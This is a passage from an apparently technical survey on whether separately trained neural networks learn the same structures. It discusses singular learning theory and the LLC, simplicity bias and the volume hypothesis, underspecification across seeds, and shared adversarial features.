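All four runs ended with similar bands and a fin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the broad organisation is to some degree a universal consequence of the architecture and the data, while the choice of heads for each job is contingent. The second conclusion is less informative than it seems, because heads within a layer have no natural order, just as neurons don't, and it means nothing that head 6 does in one run what head 0 does in another. The number of heads doing a job is more informative, and it did vary, with two induction heads in two of the runs and one in the other two.

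By this measure, runs can also follow different paths to a similar result. In two of the four runs, a group of space tokens broke away from the body of the snake during training, and in the other two it did not.

Wang's group judged the similarity of the maps mainly by eye, without a stated tolerance or a chance baseline. UMAP can distort large distances, and the group warns that the fin may be prominent because this model's tokenizer leaves many single spaces as separate tokens. But some of the agreement doesn't depend on the maps. In all four runs, the second-largest direction of variation picked out the heads involved in induction.

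Both studies concern the same small network design, and Murfet worked on both. They provide reasonable evidence that its development and broad organisation recur across runs. Neither compares the LLC of the organisation that formed with the LLC of an alternative that could have formed, so they cannot show that degeneracy is why they recur.

### Whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning

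The theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent, as the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out. A posterior does not depend on starting weights, whereas Kwok's experiments showed that changing one starting weight can send a run to a different solution. In his interview with Filan, Murfet acknowledged this difference and called the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent a prediction that assumes some similarity between them, which researchers then have to check.

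The theory is partly connected to training by gradient descent. Cullen and colleagues note that gradient descent with small batches and a constant step size is noisy, and that a process much like the sampler used to estimate the LLC often approximates it well. If it ran for long enough, such a process would visit regions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Wang and Murfet cite some theoretical and experimental support for this correspondence but call it "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

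The "long enough" condition is the weak point. Juneja's copies of BERT seemed to get stuck in one cluster or the other. With draws from a posterior, both clusters could have persisted only if they had almost equal free energies.

Cullen's group deals with this by using the LLC only to rank the solutions that fit the training data. The details of gradient descent determine when, if ever, a run moves from one solution to another. The group applies this to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. The amount of data stays the same throughout, so reaching a critical number of examples cannot explain the switch. On their account, the memorising solution has the higher LLC, and the network eventually leaves it for a more degenerate one. They report that LLC estimates track the onset of this change.

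That division is sensible, but it weakens the prediction about recurrence. Two runs stopped at the same moment could hold different solutions even if the theory ranks one far above the other. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on modular addition, 168 of which grokked, and tested whether the change in free energy predicted how long grokking took. The relation was weak. A similar test on a different toy model was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method of detecting transitions. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier. His test instead used the difference in free energy between the start and the end, so its failure is not strong evidence against the theory.

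### How much data the approximation needs

The free energy formula becomes exact as the number of examples grows without limit while the network stays the same size. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts this but doubts that it helps with real networks, which have a huge number of weights. In the worst case, according to the post, the number of examples needed to guarantee the formula could grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

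Another difficulty is that the exact LLC depends on perfect degeneracy. Add a tiny term to the earlier example, so that the loss becomes:

x²y² + 0.000001 (x² + y²)

The cross is no longer perfectly flat, and the exact LLC jumps from 1/2 to 1. But the shares of settings with loss below 0.01 and 0.0001 barely change. The exact LLC describes behavior at loss thresholds far below a millionth, which would matter only with millions of examples or more. With less data, the model behaves almost as if the extra term weren't there.

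According to the post, the theory fails in practice in two cases. The first is modular addition trained with a squared penalty. Experiments confirm the free energy given by a different approximation, mean-field theory, and no single solution's neighbourhood accounts for it. To a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are a random draw from one fixed distribution. If that is right, two runs could have the same distribution of neurons without sharing any particular neuron, and a test that matches neurons in pairs could miss the similarity.

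The second case is a pair of matrices trained so that their product reproduces a third matrix. The theory works well if the target stretches space strongly in some directions and not at all in the others. In matrices taken from trained networks, the strengths tend to fall gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the *i*-th strongest direction, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 200th direction still has 76 per cent of the strength of the 100th, so there is no clear cutoff between strong and weak directions. According to the post, treating the weaker directions as zero gives badly wrong predictions, but it omits much of the mathematics and promises a fuller account.

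Murfet had already conceded part of this to Filan. He said the smaller terms the formula leaves out could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems, and that this was a reason to look for the transitions. His group did find transitions in toy systems, and something like them in the 3-million-parameter model. He left open whether they matter in very large models.

That is a good defence of the measurements but not of the formula. The post's author largely agrees, and praises the work on susceptibilities and other results from Timaeus. In the author's view, the estimated LLC is a useful quantity, like those physicists use to describe heat, and can remain informative where the exact theory does not apply. The author's own work with Nina Panickssery found that it tracked the complexity of what networks had learned in modular addition. But researchers then can't rely on Watanabe's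 theorem to predict which solution most runs will find, and have to establish this by experiment.

### Predicting what will recur

In most experiments so far, researchers have explained changes after they happened. Hoogland's group first found the stages in the LLC curve and then looked for something to match them. They found nothing significant in the last stage of each model. Their paper's earlier title said that degeneracy "drives" development, but the published title only joins the two with "and". They leave establishing a causal link to future work.

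Wang and Murfet came closer to a real prediction by changing the training data. In one experiment, they used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to weight more or less heavily when training a small language model. Giving some tokens more weight made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

In their other experiment, which bears directly on recurrence, they trained transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. Two methods work perfectly on the training data. One checks the nesting, and the other only checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The methods give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has one of each in the wrong order.

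Both methods have zero training loss, so according to the theory, training should favor the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affects the LLC of each method, and found that the most influential examples were strings whose parentheses are almost nested or almost equal in number. When they changed the data to raise the LLC of the method they didn't want, a larger share of newly trained networks learned the other one.

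This is the best evidence here that the LLC can help predict what runs will have in common, but it has two weaknesses. First, changing the data also changes every step of gradient descent, so the new examples might have favoured one method for reasons unrelated to its LLC. Second, the theory predicts more than a shift, since with equal loss and plenty of data, even a modest gap in the LLC should make nearly every run learn the same method. If a mixture of methods persists despite such a gap, the networks are not simply draws from the posterior.

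None of these experiments shows that a low LLC, measured without changing the data, predicts which of several possible structures will recur. The group tasks studied by Chughtai and colleagues would be a good way to test this. The possible circuits are already known, and the sets of matrices for the card shuffles are not all the same size, so symmetry doesn't force all the circuits to have the same LLC. One could construct a network for each possible circuit, estimate its LLC, then train a few hundred new networks to see whether the circuits with the lowest values appear most often.

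## Does a bias towards simple solutions explain recurrence?

The LLC describes how the loss behaves around a single solution. Ard Louis and several colleagues at Oxford instead study the whole space of weights. They choose a network's weights at random, without training it, and count how often each function occurs. The common functions are nearly always simple. If training is also biased towards simple functions, separately trained networks should often learn the same ones. Davis relies on this idea when he argues that training is regular.

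### Why random weights give simple functions

A single neuron with two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₀ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If each of the three weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them produce the function that always outputs 0, and four produce the function that always outputs 1. Eleven other functions are each produced by one setting, and the last three of the 16 possible functions, including "exactly one input is 1", are produced by none. The always-0 function is so common because a negative *w₀* usually keeps the sum at or below zero, whatever the other two weights are.

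*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the same effect in a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function it produces. The seven inputs are each 0 or 1, which gives 128 combinations and 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all the functions were equally likely, a sample of ten billion would almost certainly contain no repeats. But when the researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings, the *r*-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so the most common one came up roughly once in 89 draws. If this pattern continues among functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

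They explain the pattern with a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for a wide class of maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function *f*, and K(f) is the complexity of *f*. Ideally, K(f) would be the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints all its outputs. Nobody can compute that length in general, so the researchers used a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is related to file-compression methods and is low when the list of outputs is repetitive. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the function.

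With *a* = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have, so twenty extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million. The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. If the map is simple and many settings give the same function, the bound describes the form any bias must take, but it does not prove that a particular map is biased.

### Whether the bias is strong enough

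Simple functions are heavily outnumbered. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions could win by sheer number even if each one is very rare. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), all the functions of complexity *K* together have a probability proportional to:

2^K · 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

When *a* = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When *a* = 0.8, the functions at one level of complexity are, as a group, about a million times more likely than those 100 bits simpler.

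Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They used neurons that squash their output with the tanh function, because larger random weights weaken the bias in such networks. At an ordinary scale of weights, the effects did nearly cancel. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them with equal probability does no better than chance on the rest.

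When the target function was simple, networks with the ordinary bias made far fewer errors than networks whose starting weights were eight times as large. With the larger weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, so even a bias that large can be too weak to help. Neither kind of network did well when the target was very complex.

These experiments also show a limit on recurrence. From 1,000 different starting points, and with the same training half, the networks reached many different functions. Some disagreement is what the theory predicts. Suppose each run ends at a function that fits the training data *S*, and that it reaches each such function in proportion to how often random weights would give it. If P(S) is the probability that random weights fit the data, then by Bayes' rule a run ends at *f* with this probability:

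P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

Two runs then end at exactly the same function with probability Σ P(f|S)². If the most likely function has a probability of 30 per cent and the rest is spread thinly over many other functions, two runs match only about 9 per cent of the time. Runs that end at different functions may still agree on most individual inputs.

### Volume or gradient descent

All of this assumes that gradient descent finds functions that fit the training data with the same probabilities as random sampling. Mingard and other colleagues had tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches.) They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one when it first got every training example right, and recorded its labels for a fixed set of test inputs. They counted two networks as the same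 function if their labels matched on the whole set. They reported that, for many data sets and network designs, the frequencies of the functions roughly matched those expected from random sampling.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further and trained networks without gradients. One of their methods, Guess and Check, draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, such methods did about as well on test data as SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well take up more of the weight space than those that don't, and that gradient descent plays only a secondary role.

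Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that this comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 networks by each method from 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang's starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD classified 83.6 per cent of test images correctly and guessing 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guessing hardly changed. Chiang's larger weights had produced such large outputs that the loss was already tiny once the labels were right, so SGD had almost no gradient to follow. Peleg and Hein also object that the earlier argument that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler relies on an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks.

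They found that widening a network helped SGD but not guessing, and attributed the benefit to SGD. Adding layers hurt both, which they attributed to the architecture. However, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that for matrix factorisation, a simplified learning problem, guessing gets worse with width but better with depth.

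Guessing is practical only with very little data. A random function has one chance in 2^n of getting *n* yes-or-no labels right, so 32 examples would take about four billion guesses. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Yang and colleagues had found support for the hypothesis with much larger data sets, and suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting weight settings. Their method moves randomly through the possible settings but steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed at each level shows how common that level is.

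The table shows the percentage of MNIST test images (handwritten digits) that their basic network classified correctly. "Random solution" means the most common result among all settings that fit the training images.

| Training images | Random solution | SGD | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |

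Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks as data grows. It shrank in all twelve of their comparisons between 30 and 300 images, but in only eight between 300 and 600. The advantage can also grow when measured as a ratio. In the table, the random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. It isn't obvious from these numbers that the gap would ever close.

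Two networks that are each 75 per cent accurate can disagree on up to half of the test images, so even equal accuracy would not settle the dispute. Equally accurate networks can also react differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had all learned modular arithmetic perfectly, some trained with AdamW and others sampled by a method that favours solutions occupying a large volume of parameter space. After both kinds had memorised some noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95 per cent of the original task right, and the AdamW networks about 75 per cent. In this case, gradient-based training had found solutions unlike the typical ones.

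### The odds of drawing a language model at random

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated volume in networks far too large for random guessing. They started at the trained weights and measured how far they could move in many random directions before the network's predictions changed by more than a set amount. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the region where the network behaves nearly the same. They then weighted that volume by the distribution from which starting weights are drawn, to get the probability that randomly drawn weights would fall in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

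That figure is about 39 bits for each of the 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits computers ordinarily use to store one. Either the region's estimated volume is much too low or the trained weights lie far from where the starting distribution would put them. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how accurate their estimates are, because the method can easily miss the few directions in which the region extends furthest.

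Comparisons between networks are more informative. One experiment compared two image classifiers, one of which was rewarded during training for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fit the ordinary training data, but the network rewarded for errors generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, that network had the larger volume. Its volume became the smaller one only around step 30,000, when it began to overfit. The result links volume to generalisation, but it is not evidence that volume is why training finds good solutions.

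Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training draws from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. They prefer a version in which training selects each broad basin in proportion to its size but is biased towards some solutions within the basin. Careful sceptics on both sides think something like this division is likely, since the experiments suggest that both the architecture and gradient descent contribute. The division hardly matters for runs that differ only in their seeds, because they share an architecture and a training method, but it does matter if we expect the same structures to survive a change of training method.

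### How simplicity differs from degeneracy

Simplicity and degeneracy often go together. For example, leaving some neurons idle lowers the LLC and also makes the function more common among random settings of the weights. But the LLC depends on the particular weights, while K(f) depends only on the function they compute. The clock and the pizza both add numbers correctly, so they compute the same function and are equally simple in this sense, even if their LLCs differ. A bias towards simple functions can therefore explain why runs behave alike, but it cannot by itself explain why they would contain the same circuit.

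Volume and the LLC can also rank solutions differently, because the LLC depends on how fast the volume shrinks as the threshold tightens, not on how large it is. When Scherlis and Belrose tightened their threshold for Pythia 31M, the volume shrank about as fast as it would around a single best point with no degeneracy. They suspect this is because they measured changes in predictions instead of loss, or because the starting distribution gives little weight to parameter settings far out along the flat directions.

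Researchers also measure simplicity by rank, roughly the number of independent directions in a matrix. In *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, Huh (2024) trained networks of different depths to reproduce linear functions. Shallow networks fit all of them, but deep ones struggled with functions of high rank, a difficulty Huh attributes to the architecture. Huh also offers simplicity bias as a reason for the convergence described by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because networks that all prefer simple representations may end up with a common one. However, low rank and large volume don't always coincide. In *The Grokked Illusion*, the networks sampled by volume had weights of higher effective rank than those trained with AdamW.

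### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

Simplicity bias comes with a mathematical guarantee. If training draws from the functions that fit *n* examples in proportion to their probability under random weights, the average error ε on new inputs satisfies:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if random weights fit 10,000 training examples with a probability of 10^−30, and δ is 0.05, the average error is at most about 0.8 per cent. The bound applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training examples.

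In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets to test which feature a network uses when several would work. In one data set, each example had 50 coordinates and belonged to one of two classes. A single cut along the first coordinate separated the classes. Each of the other 49 coordinates also separated them perfectly, but needed four cuts because the classes alternated in five bands. They counted a feature as simpler if it needed fewer cuts.

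They then tested which coordinates the trained networks relied on by shuffling values between examples, which breaks the link between a coordinate and the class. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. Yet the networks learned the complex features perfectly when the researchers removed the simple one.

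The same thing happened with pictures. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly using only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In another experiment, the simple coordinate predicted the class only 95 per cent of the time, while each complex one was still perfect. The networks relied on the simple coordinate anyway and got about 95 per cent of test examples right. A bias towards simple functions in the sense of K(f) does not easily explain this. Most of the networks fit more than 99 per cent of their training examples, so they must have memorised many exceptions to the simple rule, and a rule with a long list of exceptions is more complex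 than a rule with six cuts. A better explanation is that gradient descent learns the easiest feature first, which leaves little error to drive the learning of a harder one.

Independently trained networks relied on the same simple coordinate. Combining their predictions did not help, because the combination still used none of the complex features. The same small change to that coordinate fooled even networks of three different designs. Measured recurrence would have been nearly perfect here, both in the features the networks used and in how they failed.

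These data sets were artificial, so the result does not establish how often large models trained on natural data make the same mistake. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such data because they lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The paper supplies one for networks with a single hidden layer and establishes the bias in those networks. Simplicity bias may also cause harm without a shortcut as obvious as the handwritten digit. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that models can perform worse for some groups than others, even with balanced data, merely because one group's examples are more complex for the model.

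The bias towards simple solutions also doesn't always make runs agree. Some of Juneja's copies of BERT relied on shared words and others on grammar. If two features are about equally easy to learn, the bias gives no reason to expect every run to learn the same one.

If simplicity is why a feature recurs, then recurrence is good evidence that the feature is among the easiest ways for that kind of network to fit that data. Another run will probably have the same feature, with the same weaknesses. But recurrence doesn't show whether the networks recognise an animal by its shape or by the background, because runs would agree on whichever was easier to learn. If they would agree 95 per cent of the time in either case, then seeing them agree doesn't change the odds between shape and background, however many runs there are. Testing one of the networks on a photograph of a cow on sand would change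 those odds.

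## Does agreement between runs predict behaviour on unfamiliar data?

A stress test uses inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on, such as a photograph of a cow on sand. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran stress tests on groups of models that differed only in small arbitrary choices, usually the seed, to see whether models that do equally well in ordinary testing also behave alike elsewhere.

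Ordinary testing uses held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is new to the model. A training procedure is called underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same held-out error. This is harmless if the models also behave alike on other inputs. If they don't, a developer can't use held-out error to choose between them, and which one the developer gets is arbitrary.

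D'Amour's group gives one example that involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.4 with *D* = 5 and β = 0.25 with *D* = 20 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48 per cent in the second. When the group fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their starting guess for *D*.

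They distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong thing. For example, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did help predict the diagnosis, so any run that ignored it would have scored worse. Every run should therefore have the same defect, so comparing seeds can expose underspecification but not structural failure.

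### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

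The group found similar effects in models closer to practical use. Ten eye-disease classifiers that differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set, though the new camera supplied only 287 images. The group also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary sentences but differed widely in how closely their associations of professions with men or women matched employment statistics, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

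In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights, using different seeds. Juneja's group later sorted these copies into two basins, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). On held-out sentences, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average.

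McCoy and colleagues then used the same kind of trick sentences that exposed the word-overlap shortcut in Juneja's tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the sentence pairs where this shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the sentences test | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrases | 4 | 41 | 76 |
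| Relative clauses | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunctions | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Even the best copies scored only modestly above chance, and all 100 misread all or nearly all passive sentences. For example, they took "The student was stopped by the doctor" to imply that the student stopped the doctor.

McCoy's group thought the variation came from there being many solutions that training was equally likely to reach, and guessed that repeating BERT's pretraining would add more variation. D'Amour and colleagues later reproduced the variation and found that the pretraining seed also affected it.

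### Larger and newer models

Evidence on whether larger models vary less is mixed. D'Amour's group also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger image classifier pretrained on far more pictures. These copies agreed with one another more than the ResNets did, on both ordinary and unfamiliar photographs, but their accuracy still varied five times as much on unfamiliar photographs as on ordinary ones.

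With BERT, the larger model varied more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compares 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on deciding whether two sentences mean the same. After correcting for the noise from a finite test set, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.21 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large, even though this was on held-out data, where runs usually agree best. Fine-tuning BERT-large is known to be unstable, so the result may reflect a fault in the training method more than an effect of size.

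In a newer example, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions, to judge whether two shapes are the same. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on all three unfamiliar collections of shapes, but one run in one set-up and two in the other did much worse on all three. The runs differed only in how the training examples were batched, so batching alone determined whether a model generalised well.

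All these models are small by current standards, and fine-tuning for a narrow task is only one way to train a language model. The results show no clear trend with model size that we could extrapolate to today's systems.

### Agreement at three levels

Whether networks that are more alike inside also behave more alike is a separate matter, and Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured both. The group, based partly at Harvard's Kempner Institute, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. At each step *t*, a network updates its internal state *h* using the new input *x*:

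h_t = tanh(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b)

The networks learned four tasks from neuroscience: remembering the last signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave, and keeping track of a position from speed and direction. Each experiment used 50 networks per condition, and training stopped soon after a network's error fell below a threshold fixed for the task. The group then measured variation between solutions at three levels. (Their name for it, "solution degeneracy", should not be confused with the degeneracy that the LLC measures.)

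- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay between pulses, and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule *A* that predicts a network's next state from its recent ones. They then compared two networks' rules after the best rotation or reflection *C*, using the distance min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖.
- For weights, they compared the tables of connections between neurons after finding the order of neurons that made them most alike.

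On average, dynamics differed about ten times as much between networks as between two samples of activity from the same network, so the differences were not just noise. The table shows how four changes affected the amount of variation.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less | More | Less |
| Stronger feature learning | Less | More | More |
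| Wider network | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalties for sparse or low-rank weights | Less | Less | Less |

The group made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. The results fit Cao and Yamins's earlier proposal that there are fewer ways to solve a harder task. But the weights also drifted further apart, perhaps because networks have to move further from their random starting points to solve harder tasks.

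The effect of feature learning, in which a network reshapes its initial random features to suit the task instead of relying largely on them as they are, matters most here. When Huang and colleagues strengthened feature learning, the networks' dynamics on familiar trials became more alike, but their errors on trials longer than those used in training varied more from network to network. The average error on these longer trials also rose in three of the four tasks. The group suspects that the networks fitted the training task too closely.

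Wider networks agreed more at all three levels when the group held the strength of feature learning constant. Without that control, extra width tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics vary more. The four changes no longer had consistent effects when the group compared the networks' representations with a method that ignores how activity evolves over time.

Less variation in behaviour does not necessarily mean better performance, since the standard deviation would be zero if every network failed equally badly on longer trials.

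### When internal similarity does help

Internal measurements can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs if researchers already know how some of the runs behave. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) examined copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds. The distance between their representations, measured only on familiar sentences, was related to differences in their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. This relation was weaker for CKA than for two other distance measures.

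The comparison needs a reference model, though. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a later version of the test that uses 100 BERT models from ten pretraining and ten fine-tuning seeds. The reference is the model with the highest accuracy on the unfamiliar task, so researchers must test the models on that task before choosing the reference. Similarity to a model known to generalise well is useful evidence. Two untested runs may have learned the same shortcut, so similarity between them is much weaker evidence.

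*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies small language models that learned to judge nested brackets or to form English questions. Across many models, patterns of attention on familiar examples predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers tested the effects of these patterns, some seemed to suppress the behaviour they predicted. A pattern can therefore predict a behaviour without causing it, although such a pattern might stop being a good predictor if the training method changed.

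### Fragile features that networks share

Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Alterations designed to fool one network often fool others, even those with a different architecture or a different sample of training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that this happens because separately trained networks learn many of the same fragile features.

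Suppose each picture *x* belongs to one of two classes, *y* = 1 or *y* = −1, and a feature *f* gives each picture a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still points the right way after an opponent has chosen the worst small change δ to each picture:

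E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ ≥ 0

The strict definition requires γ to be above zero. A fragile feature is useful but fails the second test. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether it is robust or fragile.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features help with classification by altering and relabelling every picture in a training set. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

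On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new network got 63.3 per cent right after training on pictures with random false labels. Visible features might account for a little of this, because the alterations can leave them slightly correlated with the false labels. In a second version, all the pictures in a class received the same false label, so a network that learned from visible features would get real pictures wrong, for example by labelling dogs as cats. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent after normal training. The useful information must have come from features that people can't see.

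The group also trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. This fits the idea that shared features explain the transfer, although five architectures is a small sample. Nakkiran, whom the group cites, designed alterations that would not transfer between networks, and found that a new network could not learn a good classifier from them. Some weaknesses therefore seem specific to one network, while others come from patterns in the data that many networks learn.

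These fragile features recur across architectures as well as seeds, and they keep working on new photographs from the same source. By most tests of recurrence, they would count as something every network had to learn from the data, but they fail when someone makes a tiny change to the picture.

Robust features may recur more reliably than fragile ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples built from networks trained to resist very small alterations fooled ordinary networks more often than examples built from ordinary networks did. The difference was largest when the aim was to produce a particular wrong answer. If robust features do recur more often, then recurrence is slight evidence of robustness. But fragile features also recur often enough for an attacker to exploit them in a network the attacker has never seen.

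### Four combinations

Solutions that rarely recur across training runs can also generalise well. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained recurrent networks in sequence and penalised each for activity that could be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier ones. This pushed the networks away from the usual solutions, which store information in stable states, and towards solutions that store it in constantly changing activity. The new solutions sometimes did better than the usual ones in difficult, unfamiliar conditions.

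D'Amour and colleagues analysed a failure specific to one run. They used a simple network whose first layer stays random and derived a small shift in the inputs that targeted one particular set of random neurons. The shift roughly tripled the error of the network with those neurons but barely affected another network with the same held-out error.

There are therefore real examples of all four combinations:

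| | Holds on unfamiliar inputs | Fails on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurs across runs** | Image features that resist small alterations (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*) | Fragile image features (Ilyas and colleagues); the mistake about passives (McCoy and colleagues) |
| **Does not recur** | Unusual solutions in recurrent networks (*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*) | A weakness to a shift aimed at one network's random neurons (D'Amour and colleagues) |

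The example in the top left is the least secure, because a feature that withstands small alterations may still fail under a larger change, such as a new background. The table also doesn't show how common each combination is. If nearly all the structures that recur across runs also held up on unfamiliar data, recurrence would be a good guide despite the exceptions. But nobody has a representative sample of learned structures from which to estimate that proportion, and researchers choose many stress tests because they expect models to fail them.

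### Comparing runs on the unfamiliar data

A better use of several runs is to compare their answers on the unfamiliar inputs themselves, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. When two runs give different answers, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on a share *d* of the inputs, their average error rate is at least *d*/2.

D'Amour's group reported how often pairs of runs disagreed on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings. The table compares the minimum error implied by this disagreement with the actual error, both in per cent.

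| Model | Photographs | Disagreement | Minimum average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 16.0 | 8.0 | 24.1 |
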